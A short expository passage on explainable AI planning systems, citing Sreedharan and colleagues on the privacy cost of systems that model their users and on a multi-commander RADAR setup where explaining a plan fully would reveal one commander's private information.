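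People may not realise that they are giving this information away. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a system can cause harm if it looks like a simple tool but is modelling the person using it. They suggest that people would be far more guarded on social media if they realised how actively the platforms profile them.

A system can reduce the risk by keeping only what it needs for the current explanation and deleting it afterwards, though it will then explain the same things again next time. Privacy can also conflict with explaining everything to everyone. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version of RADAR for several commanders, who each use augmented reality to see shared information alongside private information that the others may not see. If a plan depends on one commander's private information, the system cannot fully explain the plan to another without revealing it. The system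 can still say that it is leaving out a reason, which is more honest than presenting a partial explanation as complete.
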